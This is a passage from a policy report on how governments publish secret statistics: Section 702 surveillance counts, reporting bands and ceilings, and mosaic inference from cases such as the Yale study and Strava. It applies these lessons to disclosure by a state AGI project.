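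The number of targets is more informative, but it can count one person more than once. ODNI treats each phone number or email address as a separate target until analysts link it to another, so a person with three unlinked accounts counts as three targets. The total could therefore rise just because people open more accounts. Some of the 20% increase in 2025 may also come from the new drug-trafficking category, but ODNI doesn't break the total down.

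Agencies count searches in different ways. If NSA analysts look up an American's phone number 15 times in the contents of messages, the agency counts one search term, but if they do so in the records of who contacted whom, it counts 15 searches. The FBI often runs searches in batches. If a batch of 50 includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans.

A change in the FBI's counting rules has also confused people. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki, describes a fall from 3.4 million searches to about 204,000, and then to about 119,000 in 2022. The two smaller figures are almost certainly for the same year. ODNI explains that the FBI removed duplicates from its 2022 count to match other agencies, so that five searches for the same email address counted as one. That lowered the total by about 40% without changing how many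 searches the FBI ran. The fall from 3.4 million was real, since the 204,000 still included duplicates, but the 3.4 million and the 7,413 for 2025 are different measures. More than half of the 3.4 million came from one investigation of foreign hackers, in which the FBI looked up about 1.9 million terms connected with possible victims.

The most extreme totals came from an NSA program that obtained phone records showing who called whom and when. The yearly reports listed about 151 million records for 2016, 534 million for 2017 and 434 million for 2018, but only 42, 40 and 11 targets. The law let the NSA collect a target's call records and then the records of everyone the target had been in contact with. If a target had 100 contacts and each of them had 100 more, the records would involve about 10,000 people, and every call would add to the total. The NSA also counted duplicates. Readers needed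 both figures, because the number of targets gave no idea of the program's reach and the number of records could be mistaken for evidence of mass surveillance of the whole country. The NSA suspended the program in 2019 and deleted the records.

The same effect still appears on a smaller scale. In 2025 the FBI used court orders for business records, covering only three targets, to obtain 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers. In 2023 it obtained 5,421 from orders covering six targets.

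A single document can also distort a total. Intelligence reports normally hide the names of Americans, but officials who need a name can ask for it. The number of identities the NSA revealed this way nearly doubled in 2025, from 12,873 to 24,487. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign hackers and American infrastructure. ODNI also counts many companies as Americans, so some of those identities may not belong to individuals.

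### What the figures leave out

The biggest gap in the statistics is the number of Americans whose messages the government collects under Section 702. The law requires a count of searches for Americans, but not an estimate of this number. Senators have asked for one since 2011. Officials have replied that analysts would have to read messages they would otherwise ignore and look into the writers to learn whether they were American. They say this would itself invade privacy and take analysts away from other work. In 2017 Dan Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that a meaningful estimate was infeasible.

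This objection is fair against an exact count but weaker against a rough estimate from a sample. In 2011 the NSA reviewed a random sample of about 50,000 internet transactions because the surveillance court wanted to know how many purely domestic messages one type of collection was picking up.

The report also does not count surveillance that agencies conduct abroad under presidential orders instead of the 1978 act, or cover the personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers. Privacy groups want Congress to restrict these purchases, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

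Some of the published search counts may be incomplete. According to a critique in Just Security, the true number of FBI searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown because the bureau failed to log all of them as the law required. The unlogged searches seem to have been made with tools that let analysts filter messages by who had been in contact with a target. Filtering for an American has much the same effect as searching for one, but the FBI did not record it as a search. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, cites press reports that the Justice Department shut down one such tool and the FBI then used another. The NSA and the CIA reportedly have similar tools.

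The American Prospect (2026) relays a New York Times report that the surveillance court objected to these tools in a secret ruling on March 17, 2026. Two weeks later, ODNI published its search totals without any warning that they might be too low.

### What the numbers changed

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, so every few years legislators have a reason to look at the statistics. The figure of 3.4 million searches, which ODNI published in 2022, helped make the FBI's practices a public issue. But criticism from a surveillance court judge and the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to secret records, had already led the FBI to begin tightening its rules in the summer of 2021.

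In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years. It required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before most searches for information about Americans, and required the bureau to report its search counts. The next year's figures seemed to show that the changes had worked very well. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) reported that searches had "plunged" from 57,094 to 5,518.

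Both sides quoted figures as the 2026 deadline approached. A government fact sheet of March 19, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), advertised that 98.9% of the FBI searches that officials had reviewed complied with the rules. Like the totals, that rate misses unlogged searches, which auditors could hardly review. Critics could point to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), based on an FBI letter to Congress. ODNI wrote that the FBI's searches had "increased slightly", and also used "slightly" to describe a 1.5% fall in other agencies' search terms.

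The increase may be less alarming than it sounds. The FBI sometimes has to search its files for evidence it must disclose to a criminal defendant, and the number of these searches rose from 113 to 1,081. That rise could account for about half of the overall increase, though ODNI counts duplicates in the figures for these searches but not in the total.

One discrepancy in the tables did reveal a small violation. For 2024, ODNI reported 113 searches of this kind but 114 in which FBI staff looked at the results. According to a footnote, the extra search was an earlier one that officials later judged improper.

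The statistics did not settle the renewal debate. *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Congress passed a short extension in April 2026. Section 702 then lapsed on June 12. Techdirt blames the lapse on President Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill, which was unrelated to search counts. Collection has continued because the court's March approval lasts a year. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner to restore the law before the newly elected Congress takes office. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defense bill.

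### Do the totals only look like openness?

Critics think a precise total can make a program seem better supervised than it is. They argue in Just Security that the government presented a failure to keep records as a fall in searches. If they are right about the filtering tools, the public figures for 2024 and 2025 gave false reassurance while Congress was deciding whether to require warrants.

Independent reviews offer evidence that the FBI's conduct improved. The 2024 law ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to conduct one of them, published as DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). According to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025), the inspector general found fewer improper searches than before but would not call the problem "entirely in the past" because the study covered only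 one year. The federal privacy board, PCLOB, also credits the new approval rule with helping to reduce violations. These reviews show real progress, since supervisors caught fewer violations among the searches they knew about, but they don't answer the complaint about searches supervisors didn't know about.

The legal duty to count searches also gave critics a rule they could hold the FBI to. Failing to log a search is a violation partly because Congress ordered the FBI to report how many it makes. Without that duty, the filtering tools might have looked like an ordinary convenience.

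### What makes the series useful

Outsiders can spot most of the quirks in these figures because ODNI publishes its counting rules, with worked examples. A state AGI project that reported a yearly number of safety incidents would need similar rules for what counts as an incident. ODNI also flags many of its changes. The 2026 edition notes that one agency's requests for Americans' names are missing from the 2025 total and that the 2024 total has been corrected. ODNI is less careful elsewhere. The summary states that the counting method "does not change", but a later page describes how the FBI changed its method for 2022.

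The legal duty to publish matters because the figures are secret until somebody releases them. ODNI (2026) noted in announcing the latest edition that the director had declassified the statistics. The law once exempted the FBI's searches from this duty. ODNI began publishing figures on them by choice, so a later director could have stopped. Since the start of 2025, the law has required ODNI to publish those figures.

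The fixed date prevents officials from waiting for a better moment to publish. The 2026 edition appeared 19 days before Section 702 was originally due to expire, even though it showed more targets and more FBI searches. The law gives officials more leeway over the surveillance court's important opinions. They have 180 days to review one for release, but that period starts only when they begin the review, and they can publish a summary instead if they decide that secrecy is necessary.

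In June, Senator Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the March opinion described "serious abuses" and that the administration had refused the intelligence committee leaders' request to release it by May 15. Senators could read a classified letter about the court's findings before they voted. The public had only the totals, and the opinion was still secret in early December.

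## How much do bands, ranges and ceilings hide?

American officials publish exact national totals for many kinds of secret surveillance, but a phone or internet company that receives surveillance orders may publish only a *band*, such as 0 to 499, that contains its true number. Governments also publish *ceilings*, which they say the true number does not exceed. A state AGI project could use either to disclose its computing power without giving an exact figure. How much either would hide depends on how wide the range is and what readers already know.

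### How companies came to report in bands

Early in 2013, the FBI let Google and Microsoft publish the yearly number of national security letters they received, in ranges of 1,000. After Edward Snowden's leaks that June, more companies wanted to show that they weren't handing over customers' data wholesale, and the FBI offered a broader deal. McCabe (2013), then acting head of the FBI's national security branch, described it to the surveillance court in *Declaration of Andrew G. McCabe*. A company could add up every demand for customer data from any American authority, from local police subpoenas to secret intelligence orders, and publish the six-month total in a band of 1,000.

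Bands were precise enough for reassuring customers. Facebook reported between 9,000 and 10,000 demands for the second half of 2012, affecting between 18,000 and 19,000 accounts. It had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, so even 19,000 accounts would have been less than 0.002% of them, and the exact number would have been no more reassuring.

According to McCabe, there were so many criminal demands that nobody could tell from the total whether a company had received any intelligence orders, or whether their number had risen sharply. A company that accepted the deal could not also publish its criminal demands separately, presumably because readers could have subtracted them from the total. For example, if the total was between 6,000 and 6,999 and the company had reported 5,900 criminal demands, the rest would have come to at least 100.

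Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court for permission to publish more, and settled in January 2014. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014) to the court, companies could now publish exact figures for criminal demands and put only the national security demands in bands. The bands were 1,000 wide if the company listed different types of demand separately, and 250 wide if it combined them.

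Congress wrote similar rules into law in 2015 and added two more options. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a company choose one of these:

| Band width | What the company reports | Period covered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Letters, orders for contents and orders for other data, with some legal authorities shown separately | Half a year | 180 days for orders, none for letters |
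| 500 | The same three types, without the extra breakdown | Half a year | 180 days for orders, none for letters |
| 250 | One total for all types | Half a year | None |
| 100 | One total for all types | One year | One year |

In each case the company can also report, in bands of the same width, how many customer accounts or similar identifiers the government targeted. Companies that give less detail can use narrower bands, and the narrowest bands also come with the longest delay.

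A company that receives its first surveillance order for a new service must leave that order out of the two more detailed kinds of report for 540 days. The 2014 settlement had set the delay at two years. Companies could note that their figures might or might not omit such orders, so the reports stayed accurate without revealing whether they had received any.

### Why every band starts at zero

In an example from the Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), a company receives one order for the contents of messages, three orders for other data and no national security letters. If it chooses bands of 500, it has to report 0 to 499 in each category. It can't say that it received no letters, and according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2024), it can't leave out the empty category either, because a company that reports one category must report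 them all.

A spy choosing a messaging service cares much more about whether it has received no orders or a few than about whether it has received 4,020 or 4,100. If a service could truthfully report zero, the spy would know it was probably safe. And if every company with nothing to report could say so, readers would know that the others had received something. Officials who refuse to confirm or deny secret programs have the same problem.

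Starting a band at zero doesn't always hide whether a company has received an order. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the reporting limits apply only to those already under a duty of secrecy. A company that has never received an order presumably has no such duty, and Twitter found reports from Adobe, Cisco and three other companies that claimed zero requests in some periods. If a company that used to report zero switches to "0 to 249", its customers will guess that it has received a request.

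The government applies a similar rule to a few of its own statistics. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the intelligence director must estimate how many phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers agencies obtained with certain orders. If the estimate is below 500, the director has to publish it as "fewer than 500", so readers can't tell whether it was zero or 499.

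### Twitter's attempt to publish exact numbers

In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, and much narrower bands that started at one, either 1 to 99 for each main type of demand or 1 to 24 for all of them combined. The FBI refused that September, but said Twitter could state that the demands affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users, without giving the percentage. Anyone who knew how many users Twitter had could have turned a percentage back into a count.

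Twitter sued in October. Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, argued in the government's public evidence that exact figures would show whether investigators were interested in a platform, when they first sent it a particular kind of order, and whether they were collecting messages or only records about them. Terrorists and foreign spies could then move to a service that nobody was watching, he argued. He also expected other companies to demand the same right, which would let adversaries compare services.

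The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government in March 2023 after applying strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The majority relied mainly on secret FBI declarations, which the government would not show to Twitter's lawyer even after a favorable background check. One of the three judges thought the public evidence was enough. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the decision "a new low in judicial deference". On January 8, 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear Twitter's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. The numbers were therefore still secret ten years after the period they covered.

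Outsiders can't judge the evidence that persuaded the court. Tabb's public argument is convincing for zeros and for the first order to a new service, but it is a weaker defense of wide bands for large numbers. A terrorist who already knows that a service receives 500 to 999 demands would learn little from the figure 731. Knowing that the number had doubled in six months would be more useful, and Tabb warned about such changes too.

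### Ceilings

A warhead ceiling works much like a band that starts at zero. When Britain raised its limit from 225 to 260, readers could not tell from the new figure how many more warheads it had built, if any. A government can raise its ceiling years before it needs a higher one, or add weapons below the existing ceiling without disclosing them.

Unlike an ordinary band, a ceiling is also usually a promise about the future. That makes it a good format for reassuring a rival, because military planners who prepare for the worst care most about the maximum. It is a poor format for taxpayers who want to know what they have paid for.

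How much readers learn from a ceiling depends on how far above the true number the government usually sets it. If a government always sets its ceiling just above the true number, the ceiling is nearly as informative as a count. France's promise to stay below 300 warheads was nearly that informative, if the outside estimate of about 290 is right.

Ceilings are hard to maintain when a program grows fast. If a state AGI project's compute quadrupled every year, its ceiling would have to be four times its current compute to last twelve months. The project could set a ceiling so high that it revealed very little about the project's actual scale, or raise the ceiling often and attract news coverage each time.

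### The arithmetic of bands

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a band gives away. A reader learns one *bit* when the number of equally likely possibilities halves. If readers think a number is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *R*, and a government publishes a band of width *w* within that range, they learn log₂(*R*/*w*) bits.

Suppose readers think a company received anywhere from 0 to 3,999 orders. A band of 500 cuts that range to an eighth, which is three halvings, or 3 bits. The exact number would give them about 12 bits, so the band hides about 9.

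Compute needs a different scale, because estimates of it can differ by a factor of a thousand. If bands were 10^27 FLOP wide, every training run below 10^27 FLOP would fall into the same band, but a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would be revealed to within 2%. Bands avoid this problem if the top of each is the same multiple of the bottom. If each band covered half a power of ten, a factor of about 3.2, one would run from 10^27 to about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP and the next from there to 10^28 FLOP.

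The range from 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP contains six bands, each half a power of ten wide. If outsiders think a training run falls somewhere in that range, the project gives them log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, by telling them which band is right. Bands a whole power of ten wide would give them 1.6 bits, and bands a tenth of a power wide would give them 4.9.

The formula assumes that readers consider every value equally likely (for compute, every band on the multiplying scale), which they seldom do. In general, someone who gave a band a probability *p* learns −log₂(*p*) bits on hearing that it is correct. A rival that was already 90% sure of the correct band learns only 0.15 bits from confirmation, while a rival that had given it a 5% chance learns 4.3 bits. A government can't calculate this precisely, because it would have to know what its rivals believe.

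Bits also don't measure the harm a disclosure would do. A reader who thinks zero and "at least one" equally likely gains only one bit by learning which is true, but that is probably the information the FBI most wanted to protect.

### How readers get past a band

The simplest way to recover a hidden number is to reverse a percentage. In early 2013 the size of the American warhead stockpile was secret again, although the government had published its 1967 peak of 31,255. Kristensen recounts in *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* that Donald Cook, a senior official responsible for the warheads, told a conference that the stockpile was a bit under 5,000, which was suitably vague, but then added that this was about 87% below the peak.

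Kristensen worked out that an 87% cut would leave 4,063 warheads, far below Kristensen's own estimate of 4,650. It would also have meant that the country had retired 1,050 warheads in a little over three years. When Kristensen asked, Cook replied that the correct figure was approximately 85%, which gives about 4,688. Analysts probably learned more from this correction than from the original remark, because it confirmed that their estimate was close.

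Rounded to a whole number, an 85% cut from 31,255 means that between 4,532 and 4,844 warheads remained. An official who gives a percentage may feel safely imprecise, but in this case it was equivalent to a band only 313 warheads wide. The count that the government later released for September 2013 was 4,804, inside the range. (The count for September 2012 was 4,881, just outside it, but Cook had said "approximately".)

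A second percentage can narrow the range much further. The U.S. government's fact sheet of April 2014 described the 2013 stockpile as 85% below the peak and 78% below its 1989 level of 22,217. The 78% figure alone allows any count from 4,777 to 4,998, but only the 68 numbers from 4,777 to 4,844 fit both percentages. The government printed the exact count on the same page, so the percentages revealed nothing more, but releasing only the two percentages would have revealed the stockpile to within about 1%. The fact sheet also stated that short-range and other non-strategic weapons had fallen by about 90% since 1991, but it gave no starting number for them, so readers could not turn the percentage into a count.

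Readers can also subtract what they know from a published band, which is called differencing. For example, a state AGI project might report a total electricity demand of 400 to 499 megawatts for all its data centers. If outsiders know that the acknowledged sites use 380 megawatts, they can infer that any other sites use between 20 and 119. That range is wide, but its lower end is above zero, so secret sites must exist. If the reported band had been 300 to 399 megawatts, outsiders could not have been sure of that.

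Now suppose the project opens another acknowledged site that uses 30 megawatts, and its next report puts the total in the band from 500 to 599. If nothing else has changed, the old total must have been between 470 and 499, since adding 30 pushed it over the boundary. The secret sites therefore use between 90 and 119 megawatts. Outsiders now know the secret part to within 30 megawatts, even though the project has published its total only in bands of 100.

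A move between bands also shows roughly when a change happened. If the total had crossed 500 megawatts while the acknowledged sites stayed the same, outsiders would know that the project had expanded in secret since the previous report. What they can learn depends heavily on where the boundary falls. Growth from 495 to 505 megawatts would look like a jump, while growth from 405 to 495 would not show at all.

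A long series of bands gradually reveals the rate of growth. Suppose a project reports its compute every year in half-power bands and moves up exactly one band each time. After one move, outsiders know only that compute grew less than tenfold, and it may hardly have grown. After four moves, they know it grew between 32-fold and 316-fold, or by an average factor of 2.4 to 4.2 a year. George Tenet's worry about trends in the intelligence budget therefore applies to bands too, though they reveal a trend more slowly than exact totals do.

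Some of these leaks are easy to reduce. A project could fix its boundaries in advance, publish only on set dates and refuse to give percentages or partial totals between reports. It could also leave secret sites out of the published total and say so. Readers could then no longer work out the size of the secret sites by subtracting the acknowledged ones from the total, but they would also learn nothing about the part of the project that most needs watching.

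### Delay, rounding and noise

Delay works best for numbers that change fast. Suppose a rival learns that a project used exactly 10^27 FLOP for a training run a year ago, and thinks the project's compute grows between twofold and eightfold a year. The rival can then place the current figure only between 2 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is slightly more uncertainty than a half-power band would leave. Citizens still get an exact record of the past. Delay also keeps saboteurs from learning the dates of coming events.

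Delaying publication does little to hide the size of a warhead stockpile that shrinks by 2% in six years. It also doesn't help if the figure reveals a capability that the government still relies on. In Twitter's case, the trial judge accepted that publishing exact counts could cause grave harm even years later.

Rounding to the nearest hundred reveals about as much as a band 100 wide, but it handles small numbers badly. A count of 40 becomes "0", which readers will take to mean none. Rounding to one significant figure hides some values more than others. A published 1 × 10^27 could stand for anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10^27, a spread of 58%, while 9 × 10^27 means 8.5 to 9.5 × 10^27, a spread of 12%. A single program could reasonably round its budget, because the last digits have little public value and the total is safe to release, but it should not rely on rounding to protect a secret number.

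The remaining option is to add random noise. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard for doing this, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. It guarantees that a published result would be almost as likely whether or not any one person's record was in the data. The guarantee is stronger when a parameter called ε is smaller. For a count where each person adds at most one, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so if ε is 0.1, the published count will be off by about ten on average. For a list of 349,823 surveillance targets, that is an error of 0.003%, and it protects every individual on the list.

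The method works because each person makes almost no difference to the total, but a single secret program accounts for the whole figure. To conceal where its compute lies between 10^26 and 10^29 FLOP, the government would have to add noise about as large as that whole range. Even with ε at 1, a much weaker guarantee, the published figure would on average be wrong by three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand, which would make it useless.

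Smaller noise without the guarantee has other drawbacks. If a project adds fresh noise every year to a number that hardly changes, readers can remove most of it by averaging the reports. Nine reports with a typical error of 10% give an average that is off by only about 3%. Noise would also make it harder to catch a government lying, because outsiders could no longer expect its figures to add up. A band is at least a true statement, and an auditor who can see the real number can check it. Noise is better suited to statistics about many people inside a program, such as how many employees reported a safety concern, where the aim is to protect each person rather than the program.

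## How have harmless-looking data exposed military secrets?

Bands, rounding and noise only protect numbers that officials already know are sensitive. Outsiders can sometimes work out a secret by combining facts that nobody thought of as secret. In 1951 the CIA paid a group of academics to find out how much they could learn about the American armed forces this way.

### The Yale study

William Langer ran the CIA office that estimated what other countries would do. To judge whether the Soviet Union might attack Japan, for example, his analysts needed some idea of what Soviet leaders knew about the American troops there. Langer therefore asked for a mock Soviet estimate of American forces as of September 1, 1951. Its writers would use no classified material, so it would show what Moscow could learn with very little effort.

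Langer's colleague Sherman Kent recounts what followed in *The Yale Report*, a secret article that the CIA released in 1994. William Dunham, a Yale historian, recruited 15 researchers from the university, some from departments such as classics and English. Only a few had worked in intelligence. They used printed sources that anyone could obtain and finished in about ten weeks. The work took 99 person-weeks, or roughly two years of one person's time, and filled 627 pages.

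The team gave the locations of some 251 army units, down to a signals unit in Okinawa, and described how the divisions fighting in Korea were organized and equipped. It wrote 100 pages on the air force's planes, including production schedules. It also correctly identified the navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, which the navy had classified as secret. Kent guessed, after only a quick look at the study's conclusions, that it was about 90% correct.

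The team did much worse on the number of atomic bombs. A physicist who had not worked on the Manhattan Project put the stockpile at 600 to 2,400, most likely about 1,500. The count for 1951, which the government declassified decades later, was 438. The best guess was 3.4 times the true number, and even the bottom of the range was too high.

The forces were easier to reconstruct because most of the facts were already in print, and the team only had to find and arrange them. Armed services publish a great deal to attract recruits, reassure families and win funding from Congress, and their contractors advertise new weapons. Errors in a list of units also stay small, since a wrong address for one battalion doesn't affect the other 250 entries.

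Nobody had published the number of bombs, so the physicist had to calculate it. This kind of calculation combines several uncertain quantities, including the power of the reactors, the plutonium produced per unit of power and the amount of plutonium in each bomb. If three wrong guesses each push the answer up by 50%, the result is about 3.4 times the true number.

The secret was less safe than the error suggests. An official who had known the true number later reviewed the estimate for Kent and called the mistake unnecessary. A Soviet agent had learned the power levels of the Hanford reactors, and a Canadian commission on espionage had published them in 1946. The physicist missed them, along with useful data in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. Kent thought that a reader with both sources and more knowledge of bomb design could have worked out the stockpile very closely,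 and that the Soviets probably had. He offers no evidence for this, but a government can't assume its rivals' analysts are less skilled than its own.

### Truman blames the press

President Truman heard about the study while he was preparing an order to extend military-style classification to civilian agencies. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1951), he told a press conference on October 4 that "newspapers and slick magazines" had revealed 95% of the country's secret information. His main example was a map of atomic energy plants in Fortune magazine. Reporters pointed out that government departments had released much of the material he objected to, including aerial maps of cities that the civil defense agency had apparently issued. "I don't care who gave it out," Truman replied. He thought publishers should have held it back anyway.

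The White House retreated the same day. Its clarification, also held at the Truman Library, said that citizens could assume military information was safe to publish if it came from responsible and qualified officials.

Kent largely agreed with the reporters. Most of the Yale team's material came from official or semiofficial releases, and far less came from the press. Cautious junior staff kept treating documents as secret because they were stamped secret, while senior officials disclosed the same facts to Congress whenever they thought it served the country. Nobody kept a record of what had already been disclosed. Truman's order lasted two years and, in Kent's view, did little to stop the disclosures.

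A state AGI project could easily expose its secrets in the same way if its budget office, recruiters and contractors each released information that seemed reasonable on its own. To prevent this, someone would have to keep track of all the releases together.

### The Strava heat map

Strava is an app for recording runs and bicycle rides by GPS. In late 2017 the company published a global "heat map" that added up its users' routes and showed busier places more brightly. The map covered activity from 2015 to September 2017, according to WGBH (2018). It showed no names, and Strava had about 27 million users, so the data looked anonymous.

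On January 27, 2018, Nathan Ruser, an Australian student who followed the war in Syria, wrote on Twitter that American bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable" on Strava's activity map. Journalists and security analysts soon found other military sites. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) explains that even a single soldier's patrol path could appear on the map if the soldier was using the app.

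Combining data from 27 million users failed to hide the soldiers because each point on the map reflected only the people who had exercised there. In New York's Central Park, so many people exercised that one more runner made no visible difference. In war zones, as Fortune (2018) noted, almost nobody except soldiers and aid workers was likely to wear an expensive fitness tracker. A bright loop in otherwise dark desert was therefore quite likely to be a base.

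A common remedy is to leave out any place with fewer than, say, ten users. That would hide a lone patrol, but a base with 200 runners would still appear. Like differential privacy, the rule protects individuals but not a whole group. A state AGI project would have the same problem if it published its electricity use by county, because the total for a county with only one of its data centers would be that data center's consumption.

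The map's effect on security is easy to exaggerate. Satellite images already showed most of the bases, as Bellingcat acknowledged. The map also showed how people moved around them, which would be more useful to someone planning an ambush. The Pentagon reviewed its rules on GPS devices, but no documented attack seems to have relied on the map.

### What Le Monde found with the same app

The French newspaper Le Monde has since used public Strava profiles, rather than the combined map, to follow particular people. Someone who regularly logs runs inside a military base probably works there, and the same profile may show where that person goes next. In 2024 the newspaper found it could track Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris through their bodyguards' profiles. Corbet (2024) reports that the Secret Service told Le Monde it did not believe its protection had been compromised.

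In January 2025 Le Monde reported on Île Longue, the base for France's four nuclear-armed submarines. Three people who ran at the base had stopped recording their runs on a fitness app and later started again, which helped the reporters work out when the three had been on patrol. One officer wrote on the app that it was hard to return to sport after more than two and a half months away, according to the Deccan Herald. Hiding runs at sea would not have helped, because the gap in the data was itself informative, as was the censors' deletion of a sentence from the Smyth Report.

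On March 13, 2026, a young French naval officer ran about seven kilometers on the deck of a ship in the Mediterranean. Le Monde used his public Strava profile to locate the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* and its escorts in near real time (Paganini, 2026, *French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle tracked via Strava activity*). Satellite images later matched the position, but they became public only after a significant delay, according to heise online's *Iran War*. This leak was potentially more serious than the heat map because a carrier, unlike a base, depends partly on movement for its safety.

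The navy told reporters that using the app this way broke its instructions, according to The Maritime Executive. The instructions were hard to enforce. The European Conservative's *Strava Tracks 18,000 French Military Personnel* reports that Le Monde, later in its investigation, identified 18,599 users who had been active at about 100 French military sites. Eight years after Ruser's discovery, the danger was well known, but one officer with a watch could still reveal a fleet's location.

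### Mosaic inference in court

Governments have long cited the risk of mosaic inference to withhold records. The U.S. Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts properly classified information and some law enforcement files. In 1980 a federal appeals court compared items of intelligence to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, and the Supreme Court adopted much the same reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985.

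Some of these claims are convincing because a judge can follow the inference. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act describes a 2017 case in which the State Department withheld a country's name from an alphabetical list. Someone who knew American diplomacy well could predict the missing country from the gap in the list.

In other cases, judges have relied mostly on officials' word. In 1982, a court let the army withhold a compilation of data on its combat units, the kind of information the Yale team had collected. The court said that officials' sworn statements on classification deserved "the utmost deference".

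The best-known dispute of this kind followed the September 11 attacks, when the government questioned more than a thousand people and detained over 700 of them on immigration charges. Civil liberties groups asked for the detainees' names, and a trial judge ordered the government to release the names. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order 2–1 in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). The majority reasoned that al Qaeda knew roughly where its own members had been, so a complete list would show which of them investigators had found and which they had missed.

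Judge David Tatel dissented, writing that the court had "converted deference into acquiescence". Some of the detainees had turned out to have nothing to do with terrorism, and he thought the government should have separated the names whose release could do harm from the rest. The majority answered that even the names of people outside al Qaeda would show where investigators had looked. The inference is reasonable, but the majority accepted it without requiring the government to support it for different groups of detainees.

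Courts have also disagreed about statistics, which matter more for publishing a program's scale. In 2004 a judge accepted the FBI's argument that some harmless-looking statistics would be harmful when combined with public information. But in *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, another judge ordered the release of summary figures on searches that the FBI could carry out without immediately telling the target. The judge rejected as too weak the government's argument that adversaries would study the pattern and adapt.

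### Can the argument justify withholding anything?

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the mosaic argument in 2005. In an interview with WNYC Studios that year, he said that *Gerstein* was the only case under the Freedom of Information Act in which the argument had failed. He conceded that the government usually wins national security cases, so its record with mosaic claims doesn't prove that judges are more lenient toward them than toward other claims.

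Pozen mainly objects that nobody can refute the argument. Any fact might become dangerous in combination with some other fact, and the government doesn't have to say which one or who would combine them, so a requester can't show that no such combination exists. In the abstract of his study, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, Pozen accepts that the theory is "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely, while still deferring to plausible ones.

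Jameel Jaffer makes a similar distinction in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010). The theory is uncontroversial as a description of how people learn things, but it is disputed when used as a reason to withhold, suppress or collect information.

In February 2025 the CIA sent the White House an unclassified email that listed everyone it had hired in the previous two years by first name and last initial. Officials hoped that leaving out the surnames would protect the employees. Fredman (2025), who had spent 36 years in American intelligence, argues in *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries* that this was a serious mistake. He explains that a foreign intelligence service could match the partial names with university enrollment, travel and credit data, then look for people it might recruit.

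Fredman also thinks that the number of CIA employees and the pace of hiring are very useful to adversaries. His case for this is much weaker than his case about names, which sets out steps that someone could try. He doesn't explain what an adversary would combine with a headcount or what it would learn, so although the claim may be right, readers have to take it on trust.

### A test before release

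A government could replace some of this trust with an experiment. Before publishing a figure, it could ask a separate team what they can derive from the figure and all the relevant open data. Kent imagined a stronger version of the Yale study, with 40 to 60 specialists and no fixed limit on what they investigated. He expected their report to include a collection of "unpleasant surprises". Before the 2010 warhead release, intelligence agencies carried out a related review of whether the numbers could help anyone build a bomb.

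The team should have no access to the program's secrets, because people who already know the answer find it too easily. It needs experts in the relevant technology, since the Yale physicist failed partly for lack of expertise. It also needs people with varied outside knowledge and the freedom to look for anything. Ruser noticed the bases largely because he was interested in Syria, and a reviewer who had only checked whether the heat map exposed users' names would have approved it.

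The team should write down its estimates before seeing the new figure, then estimate again with it. Otherwise officials might blame the figure for revealing something that outsiders could already work out. Suppose the team initially thinks a state AGI project has between 200,000 and 800,000 chips, and narrows this to between 450,000 and 550,000 after seeing the project's electricity bill. If an official who knows the true number finds that the second range is right, publishing the bill would nearly amount to publishing the number of chips, and the project can decide whether that is acceptable.

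The open data used in this test should include everything the project has already published, because a new figure may be harmless until someone subtracts last year's from it. The project would have to repeat the test for each release. A study the size of Yale's would cost very little compared with the project itself, and AI models could now do much of the searching, both for the project and for a rival.

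A figure may be unsafe even if the team finds nothing, because a foreign service may have more people or stolen documents, or may later get data that don't exist yet. The project could partly allow for theft by giving the team a few secrets that a spy could plausibly have obtained, like the reactor power levels from Hanford, and running the exercise again. It can't allow for future data this way, and it can't take back a number once it is public.

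The test would also help people who want more disclosure. If officials cited mosaic grounds for withholding a figure, a judge or a legislative committee could read the team's report in private and see whether the team had derived anything harmful. Officials could still argue that a rival would derive more than the team did, but they would have to explain how.

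## What can outsiders see of a large AI program without being told?

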